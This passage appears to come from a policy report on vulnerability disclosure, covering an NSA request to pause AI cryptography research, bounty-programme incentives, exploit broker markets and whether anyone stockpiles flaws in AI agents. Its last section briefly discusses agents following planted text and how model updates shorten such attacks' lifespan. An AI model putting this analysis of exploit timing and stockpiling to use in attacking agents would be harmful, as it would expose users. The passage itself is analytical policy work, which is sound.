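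The two companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

(Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers, on November 30. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the unpublished discoveries are separate and concern cryptography now in use.)

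Keeping a weakness in cryptography secret is easier to justify than keeping an ordinary bug secret, because replacing a widely used method can take years and publishing the attack would expose everybody who hadn't yet switched. But the same delay means the secret has to last longer, which is harder to achieve. If switching takes five years, even RAND's low yearly rate implies a 26% chance that somebody else finds the weakness first. That rate comes from software bugs and may be wrong for mathematics, but keeping the secret for five years would be hard under almost any assumption.

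The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. In this report's terms, a pause at two labs would reduce the number of new finds but not the rate at which everyone else searches. It would also delay research into which methods are safe to switch to.

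There is also a reasonable case for the NSA's request. Fewer people would know about each new attack, so leaks and theft would be less likely, and officials would have more time to organise a replacement. This benefit is largest if the two labs are far ahead of everyone else. Independent discovery of the same weakness by both labs would be evidence against a long lead, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether this happened.

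A middle course is to warn users to switch away from the affected methods while keeping the attack private. US officials did something like this when they urged a faster switch that week. Nothing published so far shows that the NSA wants to keep the weaknesses for its own use.

### Why a private finder has less reason to wait

An individual researcher who delays reporting a flaw risks losing the reward, because only the first valid report earns money in most bounty programmes and in the model that Oyama and colleagues use. If four fifths of finders are honest, waiting 30 days carries about a 10% chance of losing the bounty in the middle case, and waiting 90 days about 28%. At RAND's rate, the chances are about 0.4% and 1.2%. Faster rediscovery therefore encourages people to report quickly, which benefits users.

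Paying only the first person to report a bug also discourages researchers from searching. At the duplicate rate that Bagnall estimated for Samba, only about three in four valid reports would earn a bounty, and a researcher who was always second to report the bugs that others also found would be paid for only half of their reports.

Oyama and colleagues cite a study by Zrahia and others, which found that a surge of new researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic disproportionately increased valid duplicates and reduced the reward for good work. AI models are likely to have a similar effect.

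Rules against spam can make this worse. Immunefi, a bounty platform, limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment. A new researcher who uses a model to find ten flaws in an afternoon may have to wait nine days to submit the last one. In the high case, an honest rival has a 19% chance of finding that flaw during those nine days.

A finder can also sell to a broker or a criminal. Oyama and colleagues cite research by Allodi showing that underground prices for exploits are comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties. Rediscovery should lower those prices, since a flaw that will probably last five months is worth less to a buyer than one that will last years, but Herr and colleagues suggest that the resulting scarcity may raise the price of flaws while they are still secret.

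Vendors could pay a smaller reward for independent duplicate reports that arrive before the fix. This would keep more honest people searching and give vendors better data on rediscovery. The main difficulty is fraud, since Herr and colleagues report that some bounty hunters already submit the same flaw under several names. Vendors could limit the payment to researchers with verified identities and a record of valid reports.

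### Whether anyone is keeping agent flaws for use

None of the evidence above shows a government or an AI lab withholding a flaw in an AI agent for its own use. The VEP figures don't list the affected products, and Anthropic's ledger records flaws that the company intends to report. Vendors have fixed agent flaws without publishing advisories, which is different from stockpiling them. The lack of public evidence is weak reassurance, because a successful stockpile would leave no public trace.

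Agent flaws would be hard to stockpile for long. In RAND's study, unrelated code rewrites removed about one in ten of the exploits without anyone discovering the flaw. Agents change faster than most software in that sample, and a new model may not follow planted text that worked on the old one. If each new model has an even chance of breaking an attack and a vendor releases one every four months, the attack's half-life is four months even if nobody else finds it. A holder would then have a strong reason to use the flaw soon and little to lose by reporting it afterwards.
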